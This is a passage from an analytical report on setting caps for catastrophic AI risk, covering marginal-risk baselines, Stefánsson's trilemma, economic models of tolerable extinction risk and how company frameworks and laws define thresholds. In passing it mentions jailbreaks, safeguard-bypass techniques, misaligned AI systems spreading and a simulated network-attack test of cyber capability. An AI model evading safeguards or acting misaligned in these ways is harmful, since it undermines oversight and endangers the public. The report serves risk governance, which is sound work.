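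No regulator could currently add up the shares. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that none of the 12 companies it reviewed published probability or severity scores for the risks they had identified. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists how to measure risk so as to show its build-up across companies as an unresolved question.

An article in Lawfare proposes using liability instead of a shared cap. AI companies would be jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what the responsible company could pay, much as insurers in American states cover the debts of failed competitors. Each company would then have a reason to monitor the others. Nobody would have to divide a risk budget, but the scheme could not cover a catastrophe that left no one able to pay or receive compensation.

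### Measuring risk against rivals

Many AI developers look at marginal risk, the change in risk from some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that their baselines vary widely and include human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. This requirement keeps risk from rising as long as new systems don't lower the standard.

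The baselines against which AI developers measure added risk move over time. Suppose each new model may be 20% riskier than the most dangerous one already available. Starting from 0.10%, the risk of a single model can reach about 0.6% after ten models and 3.8% after 20, even though no developer made a large change. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily make the overall risk grow exponentially. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers are inconsistent about whether their baseline includes existing AI models.

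Marginal risk is still sometimes the right measure. If criminals can already use a rival's unguarded model to plan an attack, a second equally capable model may give them little extra help. But *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that total risk stays the same only under certain conditions. Accidents such as harmful medical advice probably become more common as more people use the models, so a company that drops a safeguard because its rivals have none is likely to increase the total. The paper also describes how standards could erode, suddenly after one company defects or through small, unnoticed steps.

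*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends thresholds for marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. The increase should be measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. But if each company's baseline includes the models it expects competitors to release, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

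If others will cause a catastrophe with probability q, a developer with an independent risk of p raises the total by only p(1 − q). At a q of 70%, a Full release would add just 0.09 percentage points and would pass a 0.10% cap on marginal risk. When q is small, the increase is close to p. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that with three to ten leading developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter disagreed, and the ratio does not hold when risks are large. If three developers each had an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total would be 99.2%, and removing one would reduce it by only 3.2 points.

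### System-wide buffers

Bank regulators faced a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. They examined banks one by one and paid too little attention to risks building up across all of them. The international Basel III rules that followed require banks to hold more capital when they take more risk, and allow regulators to raise the requirement during credit booms. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes equivalent buffers for AI systems that developers use internally. These buffers would consist of extra testing, independent audits, tighter access and slower deployment.

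Three measures would determine its size. The first multiplies a model's training compute by scores for its autonomy and reach, to estimate how much damage it could do. The second is the number of hours testers have spent trying to break the model, weighted by the testers' independence and access. The third is how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Requirements would rise when capabilities advanced quickly across the industry, and the largest developers would face stricter rules.

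A central coordinator would look for causes of risk that developers share, such as common model designs, training data, cloud providers and safety tests. If one technique for bypassing safeguards worked at two companies within the same period, the coordinator would treat their risks as linked. Boole's inequality gives an upper bound on the total risk without this information, but a coordinator needs the information to tell how far the true risk is below that bound.

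Mehta presents this as a design for a voluntary pilot and reports no experiments. The suggested American coordinators, an export-control bureau and the government's AI testing centre, have no power to require reports. Developers might also manipulate the measures, as banks did by choosing favourable assumptions in their own risk models. To limit this, Mehta proposes standard scoring tables and outside audits. A central bank can also lend to failing banks in a crisis, but nobody could similarly reverse the spread of a misaligned AI system.

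None of the three measures is a probability of catastrophe, so the buffers would not enforce a cap on the total. The scores for autonomy and reach are also relative to the most advanced systems of the time, so an unchanged model would score lower as those systems advance. This brings back some of the problem with moving baselines. Mehta would also relax the requirements when progress slowed, partly because rules that only tighten are less likely to survive politically. Under a limit on cumulative risk, a slow year would not justify this, because it would not restore any budget that earlier deployments had used.

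## Where the cap comes from, and the charge that it is arbitrary

Somebody has to choose the number for a cap, whether it covers one release, one year or a whole industry. Critics object that nobody can give a good reason for choosing 0.10% over 0.09% or 0.12%, and that so much should not depend on such a choice.

Suppose the developer can change Staged so that its benefit rises from 70 to 70.1 and its risk from 0.09% to 0.0999%. Under a plain cap of 0.10%, the developer makes the change, because 70.1 is more than 70. If the change would instead raise the risk to 0.1001%, the developer must refuse it, even if the benefit rose to 70 million. The two risks differ by two in a million, which changes the expected loss by 0.02 units of benefit when the catastrophe loss L is 10,000.

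The objection is partly about where the cap is set and partly about how much changes there. A perfect argument for 0.10% would answer the first complaint, but a difference of two in a million would still determine whether any benefit could justify the release.

### Harm cutoffs and probability cutoffs

When disasters vary in size, a cap needs two cutoffs. A harm cutoff determines which outcomes count as catastrophes, and a probability cutoff, α, limits how likely they may be. Suppose a regulator caps the annual probability of an accident that kills at least 100 people at 0.10%. A plant with a 5% annual chance of an accident that kills 99 people passes, while a plant with a 0.11% annual chance of one that kills 100 fails, even though the first plant would kill 45 times as many people on average.

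Stefánsson examines both cutoffs in his critique of the lexical model of the precautionary principle, under which no benefit can justify any added chance of catastrophe. He asks what follows from having a cutoff at all, and sets aside why it falls at one number rather than another.

### Stefánsson's trilemma

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a government is deciding whether to lock down. Its economists agree on how much money it would save by staying open. Its health experts agree that staying open would put at most 9,999 more patients in intensive care, and the government has decided that 10,000 would be a catastrophe. (Stefánsson leaves this threshold as x.) The government is about to stay open when another expert, a contrarian whom everyone trusts least, predicts 10,000. He might be right, so under lexical priority no economic gain, however large, can now justify staying open.

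This makes sense only if the difference between 9,999 and 10,000 patients is extremely important, but for a whole society it is trivial. Stefánsson connects the case to what the philosopher Theron Pummer calls hypersensitivity, in which a slight difference in one property makes a radical difference in another. Here one extra patient determines whether money can outweigh the harm.

A defender might answer that 9,999 is the number of intensive-care beds. Stefánsson replies that a 10,000th patient would then go without a bed, which is tragic but hardly enough to rule out every trade-off. The defender could instead treat each patient as a catastrophe, which removes the jump at 10,000 but forbids the government from risking one more patient for any economic gain.

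The remaining option, a vague harm cutoff like the one for baldness, makes the government's preferences circular. On this view, one more patient never turns a tolerable outcome into a catastrophe, just as losing one hair never makes a person bald. Suppose a series of policies starts with 5,000 patients, which is clearly tolerable, and each policy adds one patient and enough money to make up for that patient. The government prefers each policy to the one before it, up to the last, which has 15,000 patients and is clearly a catastrophe. But it also prefers the first policy to the last, because no amount of money can justify a catastrophe.

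The government could declare some of the comparisons in the middle indeterminate. If it may then choose either policy, its choices can still form a cycle. If it may choose neither, it has no permissible choice when those two policies are the only ones available, which Stefánsson calls paralysis. His trilemma is that a lexical rule with a harm cutoff leads to hypersensitivity, cycles or paralysis.

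### From patients to probabilities

If the catastrophe is human extinction, the harm cutoff seems much less arbitrary, because near-extinction and extinction may differ in kind. Stefánsson grants this for the sake of argument but notes that one could question it. Extinction may matter because it reduces the number of people who will ever live, and that reduction is a matter of degree. A disaster whose survivors died out after two centuries would be hard to classify.

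The probability of extinction varies by degrees, even if extinction itself is all-or-nothing. Stefánsson returns to the Large Hadron Collider and supposes that the courts ignore any risk of extinction below some small probability. After one scientist dissents, the courts' estimate is still just below that level. A second dissenter raises it slightly, and the courts must stop the experiment whatever its benefits. If the cutoff is vague, preferences can instead form a cycle. In Stefánsson's example, God offers a government a richer economy in exchange for a tiny chance of extinction, then a still richer economy for a slightly larger chance, and so on. The government prefers each offer to the last until the risk is clearly too high. Stefánsson adds that the theories of Lee-Stronach and Smith, which also let people ignore some risks, face the first problem because their cutoffs are precise.

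A sharp cap on probability keeps the developer from cycling between options, and from being paralysed as long as at least one option passes. But it is hypersensitive at the 0.10% limit, where a tiny difference in risk outweighs any benefit. Lexical priority is hypersensitive at every level of risk, so even the difference between 0.0100% and 0.0101% matters more than any benefit. A plain cap ignores differences in risk that don't cross its limit, including the difference between 0.01% and 0.09%.

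Making the cap vague brings the cycles back. Suppose a 0.05% risk is clearly acceptable and a 0.20% risk clearly is not. A developer that compares releases one step at a time, with each step adding 0.001 percentage points of risk and slightly more benefit, can move from the acceptable risk to the unacceptable one. A regulator can stop this by rejecting every borderline release, but it then needs a sharp line to mark where the borderline releases begin.

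A defender of the cap can't justify its sharp line by saying that extinction is infinitely bad, so that even a difference of two in a million is enormous. If extinction were infinitely bad, the 0.04 percentage points between Limited and Staged would be infinitely important too, and the cap gives them no weight. Stefánsson assumes that the badness is finite, and cites John Broome's argument that a finite species on a finite planet can suffer only a finite loss.

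Stefánsson admits that his cases assume unrealistically exact predictions, but this does little to defend a cap. By the sample-size formula used earlier for Staged, a developer would need nearly four billion trials to tell a 0.0999% risk from a 0.1001% risk. Without that many, luck and the analysts' judgment determine which side of the cap an option falls on.

### Borrowing a limit from elsewhere

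Regulators have to set limits despite all this. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes three main methods. Some regulators look at the risks people already run, such as the risk of driving, or at the risks society accepts from a comparable industry, as American nuclear regulators did when they compared nuclear power with coal. A few regulators weigh costs against benefits. Most appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries.

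Copying has produced wide agreement on one figure, a one-in-a-million annual risk of death for any individual, but not on limits for large accidents. The acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for Swiss tunnels and fixed installations. The strictest limit is 100,000 times lower than the loosest, so a regulator who wants to copy an existing limit can find one to support almost any policy.

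These limits become unworkable when extended to extinction. The Dutch nuclear industry limits the annual probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people to 10⁻⁵/N², which is one in 100,000 for ten deaths and one in a billion for 1,000. For eight billion deaths, the formula gives a limit of about 10⁻²³ a year, which no activity could be shown to meet. The regulators who wrote the formula presumably didn't intend it for extinction risks.

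The right cap also depends on which risks it covers. The United States used to limit the risk from each of three dangers in a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million. It replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is close to the sum of the old limits. A developer that applied the old limit for one danger to the total risk would be about three times as strict as the regulator intended.

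The natural risk of extinction is another benchmark. *The Economics of p(doom)* estimates that humanity would probably last at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural dangers. If that means 300,000 years, the natural risk is about one in 300,000 a year, and an annual cap of 0.10% would allow 300 times as much. But the paper estimates that nuclear and biological weapons shorten this lifespan by a factor of perhaps 10 to 100, so a regulator who counted them as background could set a limit that many times the natural rate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals set the limit well below background, allowing a plant to add only 0.1% to the risk of death its neighbours already face. The same rule applied to natural extinction risk would allow one in 300 million a year.

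It isn't obvious why the natural level of risk should be acceptable. People have put up with the risk of an asteroid because they couldn't remove it, but this does not mean they would accept the same risk from a company that could avoid it.

### Asking the public

A regulator could instead ask the people who bear the risk. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 94% of Australians surveyed expect AI to meet aviation safety standards, while expert assessments put the risk from current AI development at 4,000 times that level.

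The survey is good evidence that people want strict limits, but it doesn't give a number. The American aviation limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI system running continuously at that hourly limit would have about a one in 114,000 chance of failing catastrophically each year. If 10,000 independent copies ran continuously, the chance that at least one failed catastrophically would be about 8% a year. Both could count as airline-grade safety. A regulator also can't tell from people's wish for safe AI how much benefit they would give up to get it.

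Public deliberation could deal with these questions, because participants can hear what they would give up under each limit and change their minds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that regulators should ideally set the limits, since they have more legitimacy than companies whose products put other people at risk, and it mentions public consultation as one way to involve those people. Deliberation would give people who disagreed with the number a reason to respect it, though it would not prove that 0.10% is better than 0.12%.

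### Deriving the cap from a catastrophe loss

A cap could also be derived from an estimate of L. In the earlier release to n thousand users, a developer who puts L at 50,000 and maximizes expected value accepts a risk of 0.10%. Halving L raises this risk to 0.40%, and doubling L lowers it to 0.025%. The derived cap is therefore sensitive to L, and it also changes whenever the benefits do. With the four original release options, the 0.10% cap is compatible with any L between about 14,300 and 75,000.

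Published values for extinction differ by much more than that. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts the economic impact at $543.5 trillion, the average of a $600 trillion estimate by Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, and the world's total wealth of $487 trillion. The wealth figure leaves out the value of the people themselves.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million that American policymakers assign to one life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person. For eight billion people, $10 million each comes to $80,000 trillion, about 150 times the *Playbook*'s figure. The $10 million is probably too high as a world average, since poorer countries use lower values, but the total leaves out all future generations.

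Suppose a technology is worth $1 trillion. Expected value would allow an extinction risk of at most 0.18% with the lower valuation and 0.00125% with the higher one. A cap of 0.10% would be reasonable with the lower valuation but 80 times too loose with the higher one.

People's actual choices imply yet another value. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Even if this had removed the whole risk, the country would have given up about 13 years of GDP per person for each life saved, or at most $1.3 million, which is less than a seventh of the official value.

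A stronger way to derive the cap is from the upper limit on benefits discussed earlier, which gave 0.10 percentage points as the most added risk that any release could justify. The maximum benefit and L are both open to dispute, but a cap set this way has a clear meaning. It is loose for ordinary releases because most are worth much less than the maximum.

### Economic models of tolerable extinction risk

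Economists have calculated tolerable risks directly. In the model described earlier, Jones let a society run a dangerous AI for as many years as it wished. In a richer version, the society decides once whether to use the AI. With some probability, the AI kills everyone immediately. If it doesn't, consumption grows faster than the usual 2% a year for ever. Jones sets the value of a year of life at six times annual consumption, because a year of life is valued at about $250,000 for a typical American, who consumes about $40,000 a year. People die at a rate of 1% a year, and the society discounts the future by 1% a year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that the society should accept.

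| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When risk aversion is above 1, welfare has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. Under Jones's assumptions, present welfare is six sevenths of that ceiling at a risk aversion of 2. Infinite consumption would add only the last seventh, and ordinary growth would deliver half of that anyway, so the remaining gain justifies at most a 7.1% risk of losing everything. The ceiling doesn't limit the gain from longer lives. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy, so people will accept a much larger risk in exchange.

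Caring more about the future can raise or lower the tolerable risk. If Jones lowers the discount rate from 1% to −0.45%, which gives the future much more weight, the tolerable risk for infinite consumption at a risk aversion of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If the death rate is also halved, the same change in the discount rate raises the tolerable risk from 30% to 91%, because longer lives would then benefit a vast number of future people.

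*The Economics of p(doom)* asks almost the same question but finds a much lower tolerable risk. With growth of 30% a year, a discount rate of 3% and a risk aversion of 2, its planner accepts a risk of about one in 87,000, while Jones's society accepts 4.9% in return for slower growth. Most of the gap comes from how the models value life. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, life has no value at the minimum consumption needed to survive, and the published results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. An American's annual consumption in dollars is close to that number, so the minimum seems to be about one dollar a year. At a risk aversion of 2, present welfare is then 99.998% of its upper limit, so growth can add almost nothing.

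The next table repeats the calculation with Jones's assumption that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Risk aversion | Published tolerable risk | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Tolerable risk if that value is six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.0012% | 47,000 | 7.8% |

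The baseline of 0.28% therefore depends on valuing a year of life at about 430 years of consumption, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence on what people pay to reduce their own risk of death. Anyone who wants to use 0.28% as a cap should first defend that valuation.

Jones's figures are not a safe basis for a cap either. He points out that his model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and that many would reject this and want lower limits. The model also leaves out the option of delaying the AI until it is safer. If waiting a few years would cut the risk in half, a risk that is tolerable when the choice is to build it now or never could be far too high.

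The timing of a disaster matters as well. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a planner with a risk aversion of 1.5 would accept certain extinction in exchange for growth of 30% a year if extinction came at least 196 years after AI took over. With a risk aversion of 1, 42 years would be enough. A cap on the probability of extinction doesn't account for when it happens unless the cap also specifies a period.

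People within one society would also choose different limits. At a risk aversion of 2, Jones's formula values a year of life at 2.5 years of a person's own consumption if they consume half the American average, and at 13 years if they consume twice the average. If AI raises consumption by 10% and adds a 1% risk of extinction each year, running it is worthwhile only for someone who values a year of life at less than 10 years of consumption. The poorer person should therefore want to run it and the richer one should refuse, so any single cap would go against one of their preferences.

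Each of these figures is the break-even risk for a particular benefit. If AI raised growth to only 3% instead of 10%, the tolerable risk in Jones's model at a risk aversion of 2 would fall from 4.9% to about 1.5%. A fixed cap of 4.9% would then permit more than three times the risk the benefit could justify. The models can inform a decision about one technology, but they do not supply a cap that suits every decision.

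### What a convention can justify

A limit can be useful even if nobody can defend its exact value. A driver just over the legal alcohol limit is hardly more dangerous than one just under it, but drivers can plan around a clear limit and the police can enforce it. Similarly, competing developers may care less about whether the cap is 0.09% or 0.12% than about whether their rivals face the same one.

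A fixed number also helps a developer keep to its intentions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk was acceptable, and that a limit set in advance can prevent this. It acknowledges that the limit also gives companies a stronger incentive to produce low estimates of the risk.

This defence works well for small adjustments. In the release example, the developer chooses Staged under any cap from 0.09% to just below 0.30%, so the exact number within that range doesn't matter. A cap ten times lower would lead to Hold, and one ten times higher to Full. Convention is enough to settle a choice between 0.10% and 0.12%, but the order of magnitude still needs a justification, and the estimates of L and the limits in other industries vary by far more than a factor of ten.

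A convention also doesn't explain why the rule should have no exceptions. Suppose an option has a benefit of 1,000 and a risk of 0.1001%. A developer who turns it down for Staged gives up 930 units to avoid about 0.01 percentage points of risk, which makes sense only if L is above 9.2 million. A regulator might still refuse to make an exception, because otherwise every developer would claim an exceptional benefit. This is a good reason if nobody can check the claims, but it weakens as they become easier to check.

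Such a regulator need not believe that anything of great moral importance happens at 0.10%. Stefánsson objects to theories on which something does, but he allows that a lexical rule may still be the best one to use in practice. By the same reasoning, a cap may be too.

### Softening the edge

The developer could replace the sudden cutoff with a penalty that grows steeply as the risk approaches a limit. For example, it could subtract

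10 × ln(1 / (1 − p/0.11%))

from the benefit of each option. Optimization software often uses functions of this kind, called logarithmic barriers. The penalty is about 1 for Hold, 6 for Limited and 17 for Staged, so the developer still chooses Staged, and Full is above the limit. At a risk of 0.0999% the penalty is 23.9, and at 0.1001% it is 24.1. Crossing 0.10% now costs 0.2 units of benefit and no longer decides everything.

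No benefit is still enough to justify a risk of 0.11% or more. Stefánsson considers a similar proposal for intensive care, in which each extra patient counts for more until the harm becomes infinite at 10,000. He objects that a single patient would still take the harm from finite to infinite. This is right for patients, who come in whole numbers, but probability is continuous, so the benefit needed to justify a risk can rise smoothly without bound as the risk approaches the limit. A critic could still object that some benefit justifies a risk just below 0.11% and none justifies 0.11% itself, but close enough to the limit, the benefit required is larger than any available.

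Tiered limits, such as the three regions in British safety law, replace the sharp cutoff with smaller steps if the duty to reduce risk gets stricter from one region to the next. Both approaches are less simple than the plain cap. The barrier needs two numbers instead of one, and the 10 in the formula acts as a weight on risk, which the developer had hoped to avoid setting.

### The number inside expected value

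Defenders of a cap often reply that expected value is no less arbitrary, because somebody has to choose L. The two values of extinction given above differ by a factor of about 150, and neither is obviously better justified than a carefully chosen cap.

This answers the complaint about where the line is drawn, but not the one about hypersensitivity. Under expected value, the developer switches from Full to Staged when L passes about 14,300. The two options are almost equally good at that point, so a small error in L does little harm. If the true L is 14,200 and the developer chooses Staged by mistake, it loses less than 0.2 units. With a plain cap, an error in the estimated risk that moves Staged from 0.0999% to 0.1001% makes the developer fall back on Limited and lose 30 units.

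A large error in L can lead to a greater expected loss under expected value than under a cap. If the true L is 100,000 and the developer uses 10,000, it releases in full and accepts an expected loss of 300 for a benefit of 100. With a cap of 0.10%, its expected loss could not have exceeded 100, whatever it believed about L. Trusting the estimates of risk more than the estimates of L is therefore a reason to prefer the cap, and the reverse is a reason to prefer expected value.

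*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that companies already make these judgments implicitly when they decide what to develop and release, so leaving both numbers unset doesn't avoid the choice.

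## What AI safety frameworks and laws use

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate precautions. Twelve developers had published safety frameworks by late 2025. None of these frameworks sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. Most instead use capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which the developer must add safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon.

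### The early case for risk thresholds

In 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* distinguished three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. This is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so it should be used only to select models for closer scrutiny. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a company might require that a release not raise the probability of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points, which is a chance constraint on added risk.

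Supporters of risk thresholds can argue that thresholds tie business decisions to what the public cares about, help companies divide safety spending consistently between dangers, and ensure that somebody acts on the estimates. Thresholds also leave engineers free to change safeguards as better ones appear. But risks from AI are extremely hard to estimate, a general-purpose system has many good and bad uses, and somebody has to decide how to weigh benefits, harms and the cost of precautions.

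The paper recommended using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which would then guide everyday decisions. A company would first choose a risk threshold, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above it and which safeguards would bring it back down. Those capabilities would become the capability thresholds. American nuclear regulators derive some safety requirements in a similar way. Because risk estimates are so unreliable, the risk threshold should inform the choice of capability thresholds but not settle it.

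Companies have since adopted the triggers without the calculation behind them. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, no company has adequately shown in advance that its thresholds and safeguards together keep the remaining risk below a stated level.

### Laws that define the harm but not the probability

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that the penalty applies only to a company's own commitments, so a company can reduce its exposure to fines by committing to less. They report that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define catastrophic risk as a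 risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to submit a framework to the EU's AI Office. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that, under the Code, developers apply their own criteria for acceptable risk and add a safety margin. The margin allows for models that improve after testing, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people learn to evade. It works like the lowered cap in a robust chance constraint. Developers may express their estimates in words such as "moderate", or as a range of probabilities beside a range of damage in euros. The second format could express a chance constraint, but the Code does not specify the numbers.

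OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the company's own approach to severe risks and, according to OpenAI (2026), remains the foundation. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July. The table shows the harms that each company or law singles out.

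| Source | Harm singled out |
|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| OpenAI, governance framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism |
| OpenAI, preparedness framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
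| Anthropic | Harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, with no figure |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", with no definition |

A disaster that killed 500 people would count under OpenAI's governance framework but not under its preparedness framework. A cap also needs a maximum probability, which none of these definitions includes.

### Which rule each company's policy resembles

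OpenAI's governance framework comes closest to a chance constraint. If the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds "acceptable" levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures reduce it. This condition has no exception for very beneficial models. But OpenAI gives no figure for acceptable risk, and it considers both the scale and the probability of harm, so the limit could equally be on expected harm.

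OpenAI also treats a model as having crossed a capability threshold when the company can't rule that out. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) applied this rule to Astra, then an upcoming model. A model has "critical" cyber capabilities if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Counting unresolved doubt against a release resembles the worst-case reading of a cap, and both give developers a reason to test.

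Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, a model reaches the cyber threshold when it helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The threshold for biological and similar weapons uses the same phrase. These thresholds limit expected loss, so a large benefit cannot offset the harm. The framework gives no figure for "severe", so an outsider cannot calculate whether a model has reached them. Google DeepMind also sets no criteria for acceptable risk from misaligned AI, because it considers its thresholds there still exploratory.

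Anthropic has moved away from a cap. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy paired capability levels with safeguards meant to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. One recommendation is that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This is a chance constraint with "significantly" in place of a number, but Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't.

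Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months that explains whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. This is expected-value reasoning, though mostly without a calculation. The main claims in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) include that expected harm from known misalignment "is low" and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely".

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones could set the pace. It still promises to delay a model capable of automating AI research until it has a strong safety argument, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Unlike a cap, which is supposed to hold no matter how much is lost by keeping to it, this commitment ends just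 when a delay would hurt the company most. Anthropic does say in the policy that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

Another of Anthropic's commitments resembles the British duty to reduce risk where reasonably practicable. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, though it will not necessarily delay a release.

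Meta's approach looks most like an outright prohibition. Meta lists catastrophic outcomes that it "must strive to prevent", and uses capability thresholds to decide when to withhold a model or stop its development. But these thresholds work more like a cap on risk than like lexical priority, which would also require Meta to choose the safer of any two models below the threshold, whatever their benefits. Meta instead weighs benefits alongside risks.

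### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

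Scores for risk tolerance were particularly low. Meta scored highest, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. No company set a limit that combined the severity and probability of harm, and none described a process for choosing one. Ten of the 12 did little or nothing to track changes outside their own models, such as attackers becoming more skilled. No company set a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions).

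The scores are open to some doubt. They measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, and the researchers' organization, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third. Meta scored 21% overall in this assessment but only 5% in another group's. Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's governance framework also came after the scoring. The finding that no company has set a probability limit is more reliable, since anyone can check whether a document contains one.

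### Building a threshold from expected harm

Anterola and colleagues wanted a common minimum threshold that outsiders could check. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start from expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm each success does. The harm due to AI is this figure with AI minus the figure without it.

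Suppose AI raises the number of ransomware attempts from 1,000 to 1,200 and their success rate from 5% to 6%, and each success costs $1 million. Expected harm rises from $50 million to $72 million, so AI adds $22 million. Anterola and colleagues then multiply the added harm by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for public access, lower for access restricted to vetted users, and possibly higher for a model that anyone can download and modify.

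For cyberattacks, they put annual harm without AI at about $500 billion, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They measure capability with a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. No model completed it before April 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of harm a year. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to bring this down to $1 billion.

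They present these figures as illustrations because they chose many of the inputs themselves. The total is also a poor measure of catastrophic risk, since about 73% of it comes from common crimes such as phishing and business email fraud. Added harm of $1 billion a year could mean a thousand thefts of $1 million each or a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and only the second would count toward a cap on catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the $1 billion in SB 53 refers to a single incident, so exceeding $1 billion a year doesn't mean exceeding the legal threshold.

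Their proposed minimum threshold would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete the whole simulated attack at a fixed computing budget, regardless of the harm calculation. They argue that going from no completions to some marks a real change in ability. The threshold avoids having to defend a particular completion rate, but it leaves open how much risk is allowed.

The statistical test is also weaker than it seems. To stop one lucky attempt from deciding the result, Anterola and colleagues require the lower confidence bound on the completion rate to be above zero. But with the method they name, a single success in ten attempts gives a lower bound of about 0.25%, so one lucky attempt would still be enough. Missing a dangerous model is a bigger concern. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time would fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time and stay below the threshold.

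A common threshold would still make companies more consistent. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as having "high" cyber capability and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the same test but triggered no requirement under Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold and still has none in version 3.4. Under the proposed minimum, both companies would have had to act.

### Why there is no biological threshold

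Anterola and colleagues divide a biological weapons attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. The attack succeeds only if every stage does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If growing and stabilizing the agent each have a 10% chance of working, the attack has at most a 1% chance of success, even if AI makes the planning perfect.

Existing tests mostly measure the stages that depend on information. Models already score near the maximum on some questions about planning, and the best models score about 52% on a test of laboratory problem-solving where experts average 22%. Evidence about whole attacks is much weaker. An earlier trial by the research organization RAND found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI. In Anthropic's trials, experts scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols with Claude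 Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the company's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small, and the results had no confidence intervals.

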